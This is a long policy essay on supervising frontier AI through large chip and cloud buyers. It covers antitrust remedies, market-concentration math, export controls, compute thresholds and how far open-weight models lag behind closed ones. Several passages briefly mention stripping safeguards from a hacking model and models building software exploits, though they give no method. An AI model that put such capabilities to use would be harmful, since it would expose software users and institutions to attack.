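The strictest tool Narechania and Sitaraman propose is structural separation, which bars a company from operating in two layers at once. The Hepburn Act of 1906 stopped American railroads from carrying the goods of companies in which they had a stake, so that they could not favor their own freight over other shippers'. Narechania and Sitaraman would separate cloud computing from the layers above it. Google, for example, would have to give up either its cloud business or its model developer.

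A nondiscrimination rule would let Google keep both its cloud business and its AI development, but the cloud business would have to treat rival developers as it treats Google's own. Cloud companies would have to publish their prices and accept all customers, with limited exceptions. Chip designers and manufacturers might have the same duty while chips are scarce. Narechania and Sitaraman consider this a second-best way to prevent favoritism, because a regulator can easily tell whether a company owns a prohibited business but has to investigate prices and service to detect favoritism.

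Interoperability rules make competing systems work together. Telephone companies had to connect one another's calls and let departing customers keep their numbers. Similar rules for AI could let a developer move its work between clouds, or let an application switch models without extensive rewriting.

Governments could also offer a public option, such as a state-run cloud that competes with private ones. Narechania and Sitaraman warn that the National AI Research Resource, an American program to give researchers computing power, could entrench the big cloud companies if it simply rented from them. They also propose cooperative clouds owned by the developers who use them.

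### What the remedies would do to the list of buyers

A remedy's effect on oversight depends on whether it changes who buys chips, who rents them, or how much a developer needs to buy.

| Remedy | Likely effect on buyers | Likely effect on oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Separating clouds from model developers | About as many chip buyers; more independent developers renting from them | Better records, because internal use becomes a sale |
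| Equal access to chips and clouds | More small clouds and developers; large buyers lose special terms | More companies to watch |
| Interoperable clouds | Developers divide their rentals among providers | No single provider sees a developer's total |
| Public cloud | The government becomes a large chip buyer; more developers | The government can observe use of its own machines |
| Cooperative cloud | Many developers buy through one organization | One set of purchase records covers them all |
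| Shared data, research and models | Developers need to buy less | Purchases reveal less about who has dangerous capabilities |

Separating AI developers from cloud companies could give the regulator more information, even though it would add developers. When Google trains a model on its own chips in its own data centers, no outside cloud company has a customer to report. An independent developer would have to rent those chips, and a know-your-customer rule would then apply.

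Interoperability could make large buyers harder to identify, because they could split their purchases among providers. A lab that needed 32,000 chips for 90 days could rent 8,000 from each of four clouds. Training one model across distant data centers is difficult, but the lab could more easily run its experiments, data generation and training on different clouds. A reporting threshold applied to each provider separately would miss some large customers, so cloud companies would have to report each customer's purchases to a regulator that added them together.

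Equal access also conflicts with the regulator's power to cut off supply, because a cloud company that must accept every customer can't refuse a dangerous one. The law would have to make an exception for customers that fail a safety or identity check.

Some remedies would reduce buyer power without increasing the number of developers to oversee. If a chipmaker had to offer every customer the same price and delivery priority, its largest customers would lose any special terms they had obtained, even if they still bought the most chips. Supervision through large buyers is compatible with such measures, but it conflicts with remedies that add developers or make large purchases unnecessary.

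### What competition law can do about a powerful buyer

American competition law already protects suppliers as well as customers. In 2021 Penguin Random House, the world's largest book publisher, proposed to buy Simon & Schuster, another of the five biggest American publishers. The Justice Department sued, and a federal court blocked the merger in 2022. *Antitrust Enforcement in Labor Markets* (Prager, 2025) identifies this as the first American merger case that the government brought and won mainly because of harm to competition for labor.

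The case concerned the labor of authors whose books publishers expected to sell best. The government identified these books by advances of at least $250,000, and the merged company would have had about half of that market. Highly paid suppliers can therefore count as victims of buyer power, which matters for AI researchers and owners of valuable data.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) addressed buyer power in their 2023 merger guidelines. Under *Guideline 10*, the agencies examine whether a merger of competing buyers would reduce competition for workers, creators, suppliers or other providers. Gains to consumers do not excuse a loss of competition among buyers. The Clayton Act, the main merger statute, prohibits mergers that substantially lessen competition "in any line of commerce", so a merger that cut prices by suppressing wages could still be illegal.

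Consumers may not gain from buyer power. Lemley (2025), in *The Implications of Labor Antitrust for Merger Enforcement*, explains that a monopsonist tends to keep much of what it saves. It also tends to produce less because it buys less of the input, and the lower output raises consumer prices.

The agencies measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of every company's percentage share. Ten equal buyers score 10 × 10² = 1,000, and five score 5 × 20² = 2,000. The guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, and presume that a merger there is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that there are five to ten frontier developers. If these developers have roughly equal shares and nobody else buys the input, the HHI is between 1,000 and 2,000, so the market could fall on either side of the 1,800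 threshold. A market with few enough buyers to supervise conveniently may be one that antitrust agencies would already consider too concentrated.

In the model with a few independent buyers, the index also gives the average markdown. With the index on a scale from 0 to 1:

average markdown, as a share of the price paid = HHI / (supply elasticity of the whole market)

In the earlier example, four equal buyers had an HHI of 0.25 and the elasticity of supply was about 1.31. Dividing the HHI by the elasticity gives a markdown of 19 percent of the price, which matches the gap between a price of 42 and a value of 50. At the same HHI, the markdown is much smaller where supply is more elastic.

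*Why Labor Monopsony Shouldn’t Be Included in Merger Guidelines* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that monopsony is not the main reason earnings change after a merger, and that studies finding lower wages are questionable. Prager accepts part of the criticism, since a company that becomes more productive can change both wages and concentration, which makes a simple correlation between the two unreliable. Studies of actual mergers are more convincing. Hospital mergers that greatly increased concentration slowed annual wage growth by one to two percentage points, about a quarter of its usual rate. Smaller increases had no detectable effect, and mergers did not affect workers whose skills were useful outside hospitals. This supports scrutiny of large mergers between employers of specialists, but not a presumption against every merger.

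Merger law does little about a market that is already concentrated. In the United States, holding market power is not in itself illegal, for a buyer or a seller. Antitrust agencies can challenge a merger, collusion, or improper conduct that creates or preserves that power. A company that became a dominant chip buyer only by outspending everyone else has broken no antitrust law. Courts rarely break up large companies, and the best-known exceptions are Standard Oil in 1911 and AT&T in 1984.

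Collusion among employers is easier to attack than concentration itself, and it may be easier to arrange when there are few buyers. Apple, Google and several other technology companies settled a federal case over agreements not to recruit one another's employees. Prager cites an estimate that such collusion among technology companies in the mid-2000s reduced pay by 6 percent. Ending such an agreement restores some competition for workers even if no new employers enter the market.

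The Trump administration had not withdrawn the 2023 guidelines when Lemley wrote in late 2025. The European Commission has drafted guidelines that mention labor markets and planned to finish them by the end of 2026, according to Law360's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul*. Zoido and Avagliano (2026), in *Reflections on the European Commission’s draft Merger Guidelines*, found the draft less clear than the American rule on whether lower consumer prices could excuse harm to workers.

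### Who influences the supervisor

The economist George Stigler gave the classic argument for distrusting close ties between a regulator and an industry. Stigler (1971) held that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Economists call this regulatory capture. According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler drew on Mancur Olson's work on collective action, which implied that a small group of producers would organize more successfully than a large group of consumers.

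Suppose a rule transfers $1 billion a year from 100 million customers to five companies. Each customer loses $10, too little to justify learning about the rule, let alone campaigning against it. Each company gains $200 million and can afford lobbyists, lawyers and technical experts to defend it. If the gain were divided among 5,000 companies instead, each would receive $200,000 and might leave the lobbying to others.

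Having only a few frontier AI companies makes them cheap to supervise, but it would also help them influence their supervisor. They employ many of the people who understand the technology, and a regulator's staff may hope to work for them later. The FRONTIER Act would give the largest developers another way to influence oversight, because they would hire the organizations that assess them. An assessor with five clients paying equal amounts could lose a fifth of its income by offending one. Developers would therefore have buyer power over their assessors, unless the government assigned the assessors or paid them from a common fund.

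A Supreme Court decision has left the FTC as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department is, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*. A company seeking relief from both agencies may now need to persuade only the administration.

Supervision can still be useful. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) rejects the conclusion that regulation is always worse than the problem it addresses. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman also offers a less absolute version of Stigler's claim and notes that rules with real health or safety benefits can still favor large firms. Large AI developers also compete with one another, so a rule that suits the leader may hurt a lower-ranked rival and give it a reason to object.

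The antimonopoly program is also vulnerable to capture. Officials who set cloud prices or judge complaints of favoritism would deal regularly with the same few cloud companies. Structural separation is probably less vulnerable, because there is less to negotiate once the rule is in force.

### More developers and the pressure to race

The main safety objection to the antimonopoly program is that it would create more developers, who would be harder to monitor and more tempted to cut corners. A regulator with 50 examiners could assign ten to each of five developers, but only two to each of 25. If every developer independently had a 2 percent chance of a serious accident each year, the chance of at least one accident would be about 10 percent with five developers and 40 percent with 25. This calculation overstates the difference if the additional developers are smaller and less advanced, but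 understates it if competition makes all developers less careful.

Korinek and Vipra worry about concentration but take this objection seriously. They warn that competition may lead developers to neglect safety research, and that a government might have to sacrifice some benefits of competition if AI became dangerous enough. They also note that letting anyone download models helps competition but would no longer be feasible if the models posed severe risks.

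Keeping the number of developers small does not prevent a race, however. As of November 2024, all four leading labs had released or updated their top models within the previous three months. OpenAI had repeatedly released an update soon after a rival took first place in a popular ranking. Two or three evenly matched companies could race as hard as ten, so a government that tolerated concentration for safety's sake would still need rules on testing and release.

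Defenders of the antimonopoly program can also answer the concern that regulators would have to watch more companies. Narechania and Sitaraman's list of tools includes licensing and know-your-customer duties for cloud companies. A law could entitle any registered developer to rent chips at the published price if it identified its owners and accepted the safety rules for its size. Small labs would then have a reason to register, and the regulator would learn about them before they trained large models. The regulator would need more staff, but no lab would have to stay hidden to compete. Access rules alone would not slow a race, but applying the same testing requirements to every developer of similar capability would reduce the advantage of skipping tests.

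The 1956 antitrust settlement with AT&T is a precedent for opening a market without breaking up the dominant company. It required AT&T to license more than 7,800 patents and kept it out of industries beyond telecommunications. Corrigan cites research finding that later innovation building on those patents rose by 15 percent in other fields, much of it by small and medium-sized companies. AT&T kept its telephone monopoly for almost three more decades, so regulators still knew whom to supervise. A similar order to share AI research could help someone build a dangerous model with too few chips to attract a regulator's attention, a risk that the telephone patents did not carry.

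## The case that buyers are the wrong target or only a temporary one

A regulator that watches large buyers will miss developers that need few chips, and it usually has no authority over developers in other countries. Some critics conclude that the controls should instead apply to the companies that sell to AI developers, because there are fewer of them and they are harder to replace. Others expect any control over large purchases to become less effective, because smaller developers keep matching what the largest could do some months earlier.

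### How few sellers there are

Several companies contribute to an AI chip before a developer can use it. One company, most often Nvidia, designs the processor. Another, usually TSMC of Taiwan, manufactures it using ASML's lithography machines, which print the circuits. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data quickly.

TSMC earned 75 percent of contract chipmakers' revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights*. That figure includes simple chips for cars and appliances, so it probably understates TSMC's share of AI chips. The memory shares below are second-quarter estimates from EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%*, and they add up to 101 percent because of rounding.

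| Stage | Main companies, with share of revenue where known |
|---|---|
| Most advanced lithography machines | ASML (100 percent) |
| Contract chip manufacturing | TSMC (75 percent), Samsung (6), SMIC (5) |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix (50 percent), Samsung (33), Micron (18) |
| AI chip design | Nvidia, followed by Google, AMD, Amazon and others |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, followed by many smaller companies |
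| Frontier models | Five to ten American developers |

Several parts of the chip supply chain are more concentrated than AI development. On the concentration index that antitrust agencies use, the most advanced lithography scores 10,000, contract manufacturing about 5,700 and high-bandwidth memory about 3,900. Five to ten developers of equal size would score 1,000 to 2,000. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, identifies four substantive providers of closed models, and counting only those four, at equal size, would raise the developers' score to only 2,500.

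New developers can also enter faster than new suppliers. xAI needed 17 months to build a top-three model, while no company yet sells a rival to ASML's best machines. Chip manufacturing is somewhat more open. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) reports that Intel and Samsung were both selling chips from their newest production processes in early 2026, before TSMC was. But both buy their machines from ASML. A customer that lost its place at TSMC would also struggle to get another. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) reports that AI server chips kept two generations of TSMC's advanced production lines fully booked.

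### What export controls can and cannot do

Since October 2022 the United States has required companies to get a license before shipping China the most powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. The rules also cover foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, so they apply to TSMC as well as Nvidia.

The Commerce Department can stop Nvidia from supplying a data center in Shanghai that American inspectors cannot visit. This control takes effect before anyone trains a model, and it doesn't depend on the buyer's honesty about its plans. It also applies to an unknown lab from its first order, even if the lab has no revenue.

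The seller knows little about the chips once they have shipped. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, describes the limits in the Biden administration's abandoned worldwide rule on chip exports. Close allies could buy freely, while China and other adversaries could buy almost nothing. Most other countries could import up to 50,000 advanced chips, or more if the buyers met strict security requirements.

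Under the same assumptions, 50,000 H100s could perform about 6 × 10^26 operations in a year, enough for six training runs at the 10^26 threshold. The cap would have to be below 8,000 chips to prevent even one such run in a year, and a cap that low would also hold back ordinary businesses.

A buyer can also resell its chips or rent time on them to someone the seller would have refused. Sellers have reasons to look for gaps in the rules too. After the 2022 rule, Nvidia sold China modified chips, the A800 and H800, that fell just below the limits, until the Commerce Department tightened the limits a year later. Governments can also change their policies. In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the revenue going to the U.S. government. Because ASML, TSMC and SK hynix are foreign companies, the U.S.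 government needs either their governments' cooperation or legal authority over the American technology they use.

The research group Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Export controls have therefore not kept Chinese developers from coming within months of the frontier. The controls may have lengthened the lag, but American companies also had more money and an earlier start, and nobody knows what the lag would have been without the controls.

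Export controls work well for denying chips to a developer that a government already distrusts, but they are much less useful for supervising one that the government is willing to let continue, because supervision requires inside knowledge of the developer's models.

### Why small budgets might catch up

Controls on sellers and on large buyers both assume that a dangerous model takes a great deal of computing. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that developers with small, fixed budgets will eventually come close to the best models. They start from a formula, fitted to earlier training runs, for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text:

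loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

Here C is the number of operations in the training run. No amount of computing brings the loss below 1.7, because human writing is partly unpredictable. Each tenfold increase in computing removes 30 percent of the remaining loss above that floor, so each improvement is smaller than the last.

Gundlach and colleagues then compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with a leader that starts at $1,000 and spends 3.57 times as much each year. Both benefit from better chips, which provide 1.4 times as much computing per dollar every year, and from better algorithms, which make each operation 2.8 times as productive. The small developer's effective computing therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year, and the leader's 14-fold. Their equations give these gaps:

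| Years since the start | Leader's training budget | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | $67,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.09 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.03 |

The leader pulls ahead at first, while extra computing still brings large improvements. Later both developers approach the floor and the gap narrows. It is widest at:

ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (0.155 × ln 3.57) = 3.3 years

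An older estimate of the returns to computing puts the peak at roughly a decade instead. Gundlach and colleagues call the period of the leader's advantage a "governance window", in which rules can focus on a few organizations and those organizations can learn to handle powerful models safely. They add that these organizations could also use the time to accumulate power.

Measuring the gap in time makes the result less reassuring for small developers and less alarming for regulators. The $1,000 developer reaches the leader's year-10 performance only in year 19, and this delay keeps growing even as the gap in loss shrinks. Small developers effectively catch up only if the last small improvements in loss don't matter much.

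Small differences in performance may matter a great deal for long tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, includes a test that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. If a model had one chance at each step and succeeded 95 percent of the time, it would complete the whole attack 19 percent of the time. At 90 percent per step, it would complete the attack only 3 percent of the time. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in contests, where a small edge can decide who wins.

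Gundlach and colleagues also say they are uncertain whether their result holds for newer training methods, which developers now use heavily. The floor exists because AI models learn to imitate human text. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems, can take it beyond what people have written, and training on text produced by other models may do the same. Their own data are mixed. Among models sold at similar low prices, the gap to the best model has narrowed quickly, but a comparison of models by size was inconclusive and may even show the gap widening.

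Actual training runs are stronger evidence against computing thresholds than the $1,000 developer. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10^24 operations, which is below both the American and European thresholds. The model scored almost as high on Epoch's index as OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, which Epoch more speculatively estimates took 6.6 × 10^25. By the same arithmetic as before, the Kimi run would have needed about 1,900 H100s for 90 days, at a rental cost of around $8 million. This cost estimate leaves out failed experiments, salaries and whatever Moonshot learned from stronger models, so a spending trigger might have been more likely than a computing trigger to catch a developer like this.

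### When the computing moves to later stages

Most thresholds were a response to pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Caputo argued in early 2025 that pretraining had suited regulators well because it needed so much computing that only a few companies could afford it, and its results were fairly predictable, so a government could see roughly what was coming and from whom.

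Caputo thought this was ending. Leading labs were reportedly disappointed with their latest large pretraining runs, and some researchers blamed a shortage of good text. Developers were getting better results from models like o1 by using more computing power at inference, the stage when a finished model answers questions. Caputo expected that if pretraining stopped yielding improvements, large companies would need fewer chips for it. Chips would then become cheaper, and many more companies would reach the same level and compete to surpass it.

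But he also described how the largest companies might stay ahead by paying for more inference, using their existing models to produce training data, and eventually using their computing to automate research. This second forecast has held up better on the supply of chips. TSMC's advanced lines are full, and researchers cited in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that demand for AI output was growing about tenfold a year while the capacity to produce it grew only three- to fourfold. Large buyers of computing still matter, but a growing part of their use falls outside a law that counts only training.

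*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds no obligation tied to inference in the European Union's computing threshold, the revoked American executive order or Britain's voluntary code. In its example, a developer could get a capability that would normally take 10^26 training operations from a model trained with 10^24, by having the model try many answers or reason for longer. Training that model would take about 320 H100s for 90 days. A regulator checking chip purchases would probably notice the developer only if the developer then ran the model on a large scale.

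Caputo suggests counting all the computing that goes into developing and running a model. Cloud companies could report a customer whose use of a model passed a threshold tied to the computing used to train it. He concedes that this would fail if dangerous uses needed no more computing than harmless ones, and that it would be more intrusive because someone would have to find out what the customer was doing.

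Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and rated 15 of them as relying on basic technology that major providers already use. Those ratings mean only that the technology exists, and he did most of the rating himself. A second rater checked seven of the 20, agreed on five and was slightly more pessimistic about the other two. None of the 20 would be adequate against a government running its own models. Checking customers is also harder for inference than for training, because a provider must deal with many small automated requests instead of a few large orders.

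### Models that nobody has to buy

These proposals depend on a cloud company or developer that can see how people use a model. People can use open-weight models without one, because the developers publish the weights and anyone with suitable hardware can download, alter and run them.

American companies are adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customize and good enough, according to a congressional investigation described in Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). Airbnb runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, and Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that both companies told investigators they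 had paid the Chinese developers nothing. A regulator who tracked only the companies' payments for AI models could therefore miss their reliance on Chinese ones.

For airlines, shops and food delivery, the main concern may be dependence on foreign suppliers. Safety is a bigger concern when a model can help with serious crimes. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which ran the investigation with the House's committee on China, writes that someone could strip the safeguards from one highly capable hacking model with a few thousand dollars of computing. It also cites public reports that an attacker used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model to breach several large South Korean financial institutions in the autumn of 2026.

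Using such a model costs too little to attract attention. AISI estimated that a long attempt at one of its simulated attacks cost about $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A comparable closed model cost about $85.

The committees recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and requiring a list of the AI components inside a product. Such a list would help a bank learn which AI its suppliers use, but criminals would not provide one. Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* noted in August that the White House's voluntary review of models for hacking risks reportedly left out open-weight models.

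### How much time the lag gives

Supporters of supervising large buyers can reply that dangerous capabilities still appear first in closed models from the biggest spenders. AISI calls the delay before open-weight models catch up "preparation time", when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses.

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each day from January to May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher than the closed one. The average had been three months between 2023 and October 2025. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index and measures the time from when a closed model first matched each open-weight model's score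 to when that open-weight model's weights became public. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a separate figure for hacking.

| Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|
| General ability, average for January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 to 6 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, weights released November 4, 2026 (Raschka) | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo, weights released December 1, 2026 (Raschka) | 175 days |
| Hacking, models tested by July 2026 (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
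| Hacking, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |

On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on Raschka's index, but it was 93 days behind, because a model's lag grows by a day each day after its release.

The true lag is probably longer than most of these figures suggest. Open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are secret, and *How far behind are open models?* (2026) concludes that the gap is almost twice what public tests show. Faults at the companies hosting the open models might explain some of that difference. Closed developers also keep some of their best models to themselves.

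For hacking, though, the lag between frontier and open-weight models was short even after a sudden jump at the frontier. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview produced one of the largest jumps AISI had seen, and in July AISI cautioned that its results could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat it. By September an American developer had reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits (programs that use a software flaw) at a comparable level. The House committee puts the lag at five months.

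The five-month lag before open-weight models catch up leaves plenty of time for the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour incident reports, but less for the bill's other measures. A provisional suspension followed by one final order would last up to 135 days, so an open-weight model might match the suspended one before the order expired. The top tier's assessments happen every six months, which is about as long as the lag, and the middle tier's audits happen only once a year.

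Private companies face similar limits. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system would take six months, though most of the others would be easier to replace. Software makers can often fix a known flaw within weeks, but publishing the fix can reveal the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

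Supervising the largest developers could give defenders more time to prepare, because a developer usually knows what its model can do before the public does. If a developer warned the government two months before release, and open-weight models caught up four months after release, defenders would have six months. If the warning came a month after release, they would have three. The FRONTIER Act's summaries of risks from internal use could provide that early warning if they were frequent enough.

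Large developers can also make themselves harder to copy. The House committee says federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and reproduce their abilities. Requiring the largest developers to detect such accounts and protect their weights might lengthen the lag, even for rivals that no American regulator could inspect. The requirement would have to work before a rival published its model, because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them.

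## Chips: how few buyers there are, and who has the upper hand

Much of the disagreement over large buyers depends on how few companies buy AI chips and whether those companies can dictate terms to Nvidia. The buyers are hard to count because one chip can have three customers. A server maker may buy it from Nvidia, a cloud company may buy the finished server, and a developer may rent time on it.

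### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The industry calls them hyperscalers because of the size of their data centers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts Google's share at about a quarter of the world total and Meta's at about a tenth. Google has the most because it designs its own AI chips, tensor processing units (TPUs).

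Companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they have, so Epoch AI estimates the number sold from chipmakers' revenue and typical prices. It then divides Nvidia's chips among owners, using Nvidia's statements about its largest customers and analysts' estimates of what each one bought, and checks the result against the companies' capital spending. For example, analysts had put Meta at about 11 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2024. If that figure had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a smaller share of Meta's capital spending while Meta was expanding in AI. Epoch AI therefore raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue to about 13 percent.

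The estimate leaves out some owners and the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, and it has no separate figure for chips smuggled into China. Its unit is the H100-equivalent, which compares a chip's top speed at one kind of arithmetic with that of an Nvidia H100. This doesn't account for memory and software, which also affect how useful a chip is.

Five owners hold most of the computing power, but the other 29 percent is still a lot. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so other owners held nearly 6 million. A training run at the 10^26 threshold takes about 32,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days. The other owners could therefore have done about 180 such runs at once if they had gathered their chips into large clusters and used them for nothing else.

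### What Nvidia's sales figures show

Nvidia must tell investors about any customer that accounts for a large part of its revenue. Three unnamed direct customers accounted for 16, 15 and 13 percent of revenue in the six months to July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* (2026). A direct customer is whoever pays Nvidia, often a company that assembles servers for someone else, so these shares may not show how concentrated the chips' final buyers are. A regulator that contacted only these three customers might not reach anyone who trains a model.

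Nvidia also splits its data center revenue between hyperscale customers (public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies) and everyone else. The hyperscale figure apparently includes chips that hyperscalers buy through server makers, so this split is a better guide to who ends up with the chips.

| Quarter ending | Data center revenue | Hyperscale share, original figures | Hyperscale share, revised figures |
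|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $51.2 billion | 59% | 69% |
| January 2026 | $62.3 billion | 54% | 68% |
| April 2026 | $75.2 billion | 50% | 57% |
| July 2026 | $89.0 billion | – | 55% |
| October 2026 | $107.6 billion | – | 56% |

The two sets of figures differ because of one company. In the quarter ending July 2026, Nvidia moved it into the hyperscale group, citing a change in the company's business model, and revised the earlier quarters to match. The revisions show that the company bought $8.4 billion of data center products in the quarter ending January 2026 alone. Nvidia did not name the company. It may be SpaceX, which now owns xAI, because SpaceX has started renting computing to other developers, but this is a guess.

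On either set of figures, the hyperscale share fell sharply in early 2026 and has since stayed near 55 percent. The latest split comes from secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's November filing. Hyperscale customers spent $60.1 billion in the quarter, 71 percent more than a year earlier, while everyone else's spending nearly tripled to $47.5 billion.

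Many of these other buyers are neoclouds, newer cloud companies such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out AI chips. Their growth makes computing power look more widely spread than it is, because hyperscalers rent from them when their own data centers are full. But some of this growth puts chips beyond the reach of American inspectors. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Colette Kress listed neoclouds in Armenia, India, Malaysia and elsewhere, and said sales for national AI projects had more than tripled in a year.

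The hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's sales could fall while their share of all AI computing held steady, because Google and Amazon also add chips of their own design. Epoch AI's 71 percent figure covers all the computing the hyperscalers had accumulated by December 2025, before most of the fall in their share of Nvidia's sales. The figure is probably a little out of date, but one year of sales to more varied buyers would not spread ownership from five dominant owners to dozens.

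### Developers that rent

In some of the most important cases, the company that uses AI chips is not the one that owns them. Cloud companies own nearly all the computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Google and Meta own enormous numbers of chips, but their AI labs share them with advertising systems, other products and, at Google, outside customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each of five leading developers was using in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers combined.

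| Developer | Computing used (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 | Mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 | Mainly Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 | Mainly Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 | Mainly SpaceX |

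Of the two big renters, OpenAI has the better-supported figure. OpenAI disclosed that its computing drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts that power into chips using the mix of models Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion cloud bill gives a similar figure, 1.64 million chips. Anthropic's figure relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors how much power it thought Anthropic had.

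If these five developers were the whole market, its Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (the sum of squared percentage shares) would be:

28.4² + 25.8² + 19.4² + 16.3² + 10.0² ≈ 2,200

The concentration score of 2,200 is above the threshold of 1,800 in the US merger guidelines. But five companies of equal size would score 2,000, so nearly all of the 2,200 comes from the decision to count only five companies.

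The five developers probably use less than half of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, assuming chips enter use three months after they are sold. Their 6.1 million would be 38 percent of that. Each developer has 4 to 11 percent of the world total, and together they add only about 325 to the index. If ten other users split the rest equally, the index would be about 700.

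The relevant shares for judging who might have power over Nvidia are buyers' shares of Nvidia's own sales. For 2025, Epoch AI attributes about 21 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue to Microsoft, 13 percent to Meta, 9 percent each to Amazon and Google, and 7 to 8 percent to Oracle. These five add about 830 to the index, and the many smaller buyers would add somewhat more. The formula that turns this index into an average markdown does not apply here, because it assumes that suppliers are too small to influence the price.

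Use of computing may become more concentrated even as Nvidia's customers become more varied. OpenAI's computing roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. As a simple illustration, Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's AI computing between them and keep outgrowing the world total by the same margin. They would have 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. If they split that 80 percent evenly, those two alone would add 3,200 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of concentration. A regulator would then have fewer developers to watch, but their computing would be spread across more owners.

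### What happens if a buyer offers less

Nvidia's profits suggest that its buyers don't have the upper hand. In the quarter ending October 2026, Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8 percent, the share of revenue left after paying to make its products, which means it sold them for about four times what they cost to make. Gross margin doesn't include research, a large expense for chip designers, but Nvidia kept 67 percent of its revenue even after paying for research and overhead.

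But a high margin doesn't prove that buyers are weak. If a chip costs 10 to make, sells for 40 and is worth 100 to its buyer, the seller has a 75 percent margin and the buyer still gets two-thirds of the total gain from the sale. A better test of buyers' power is what Nvidia would do if a customer refused to pay its price.

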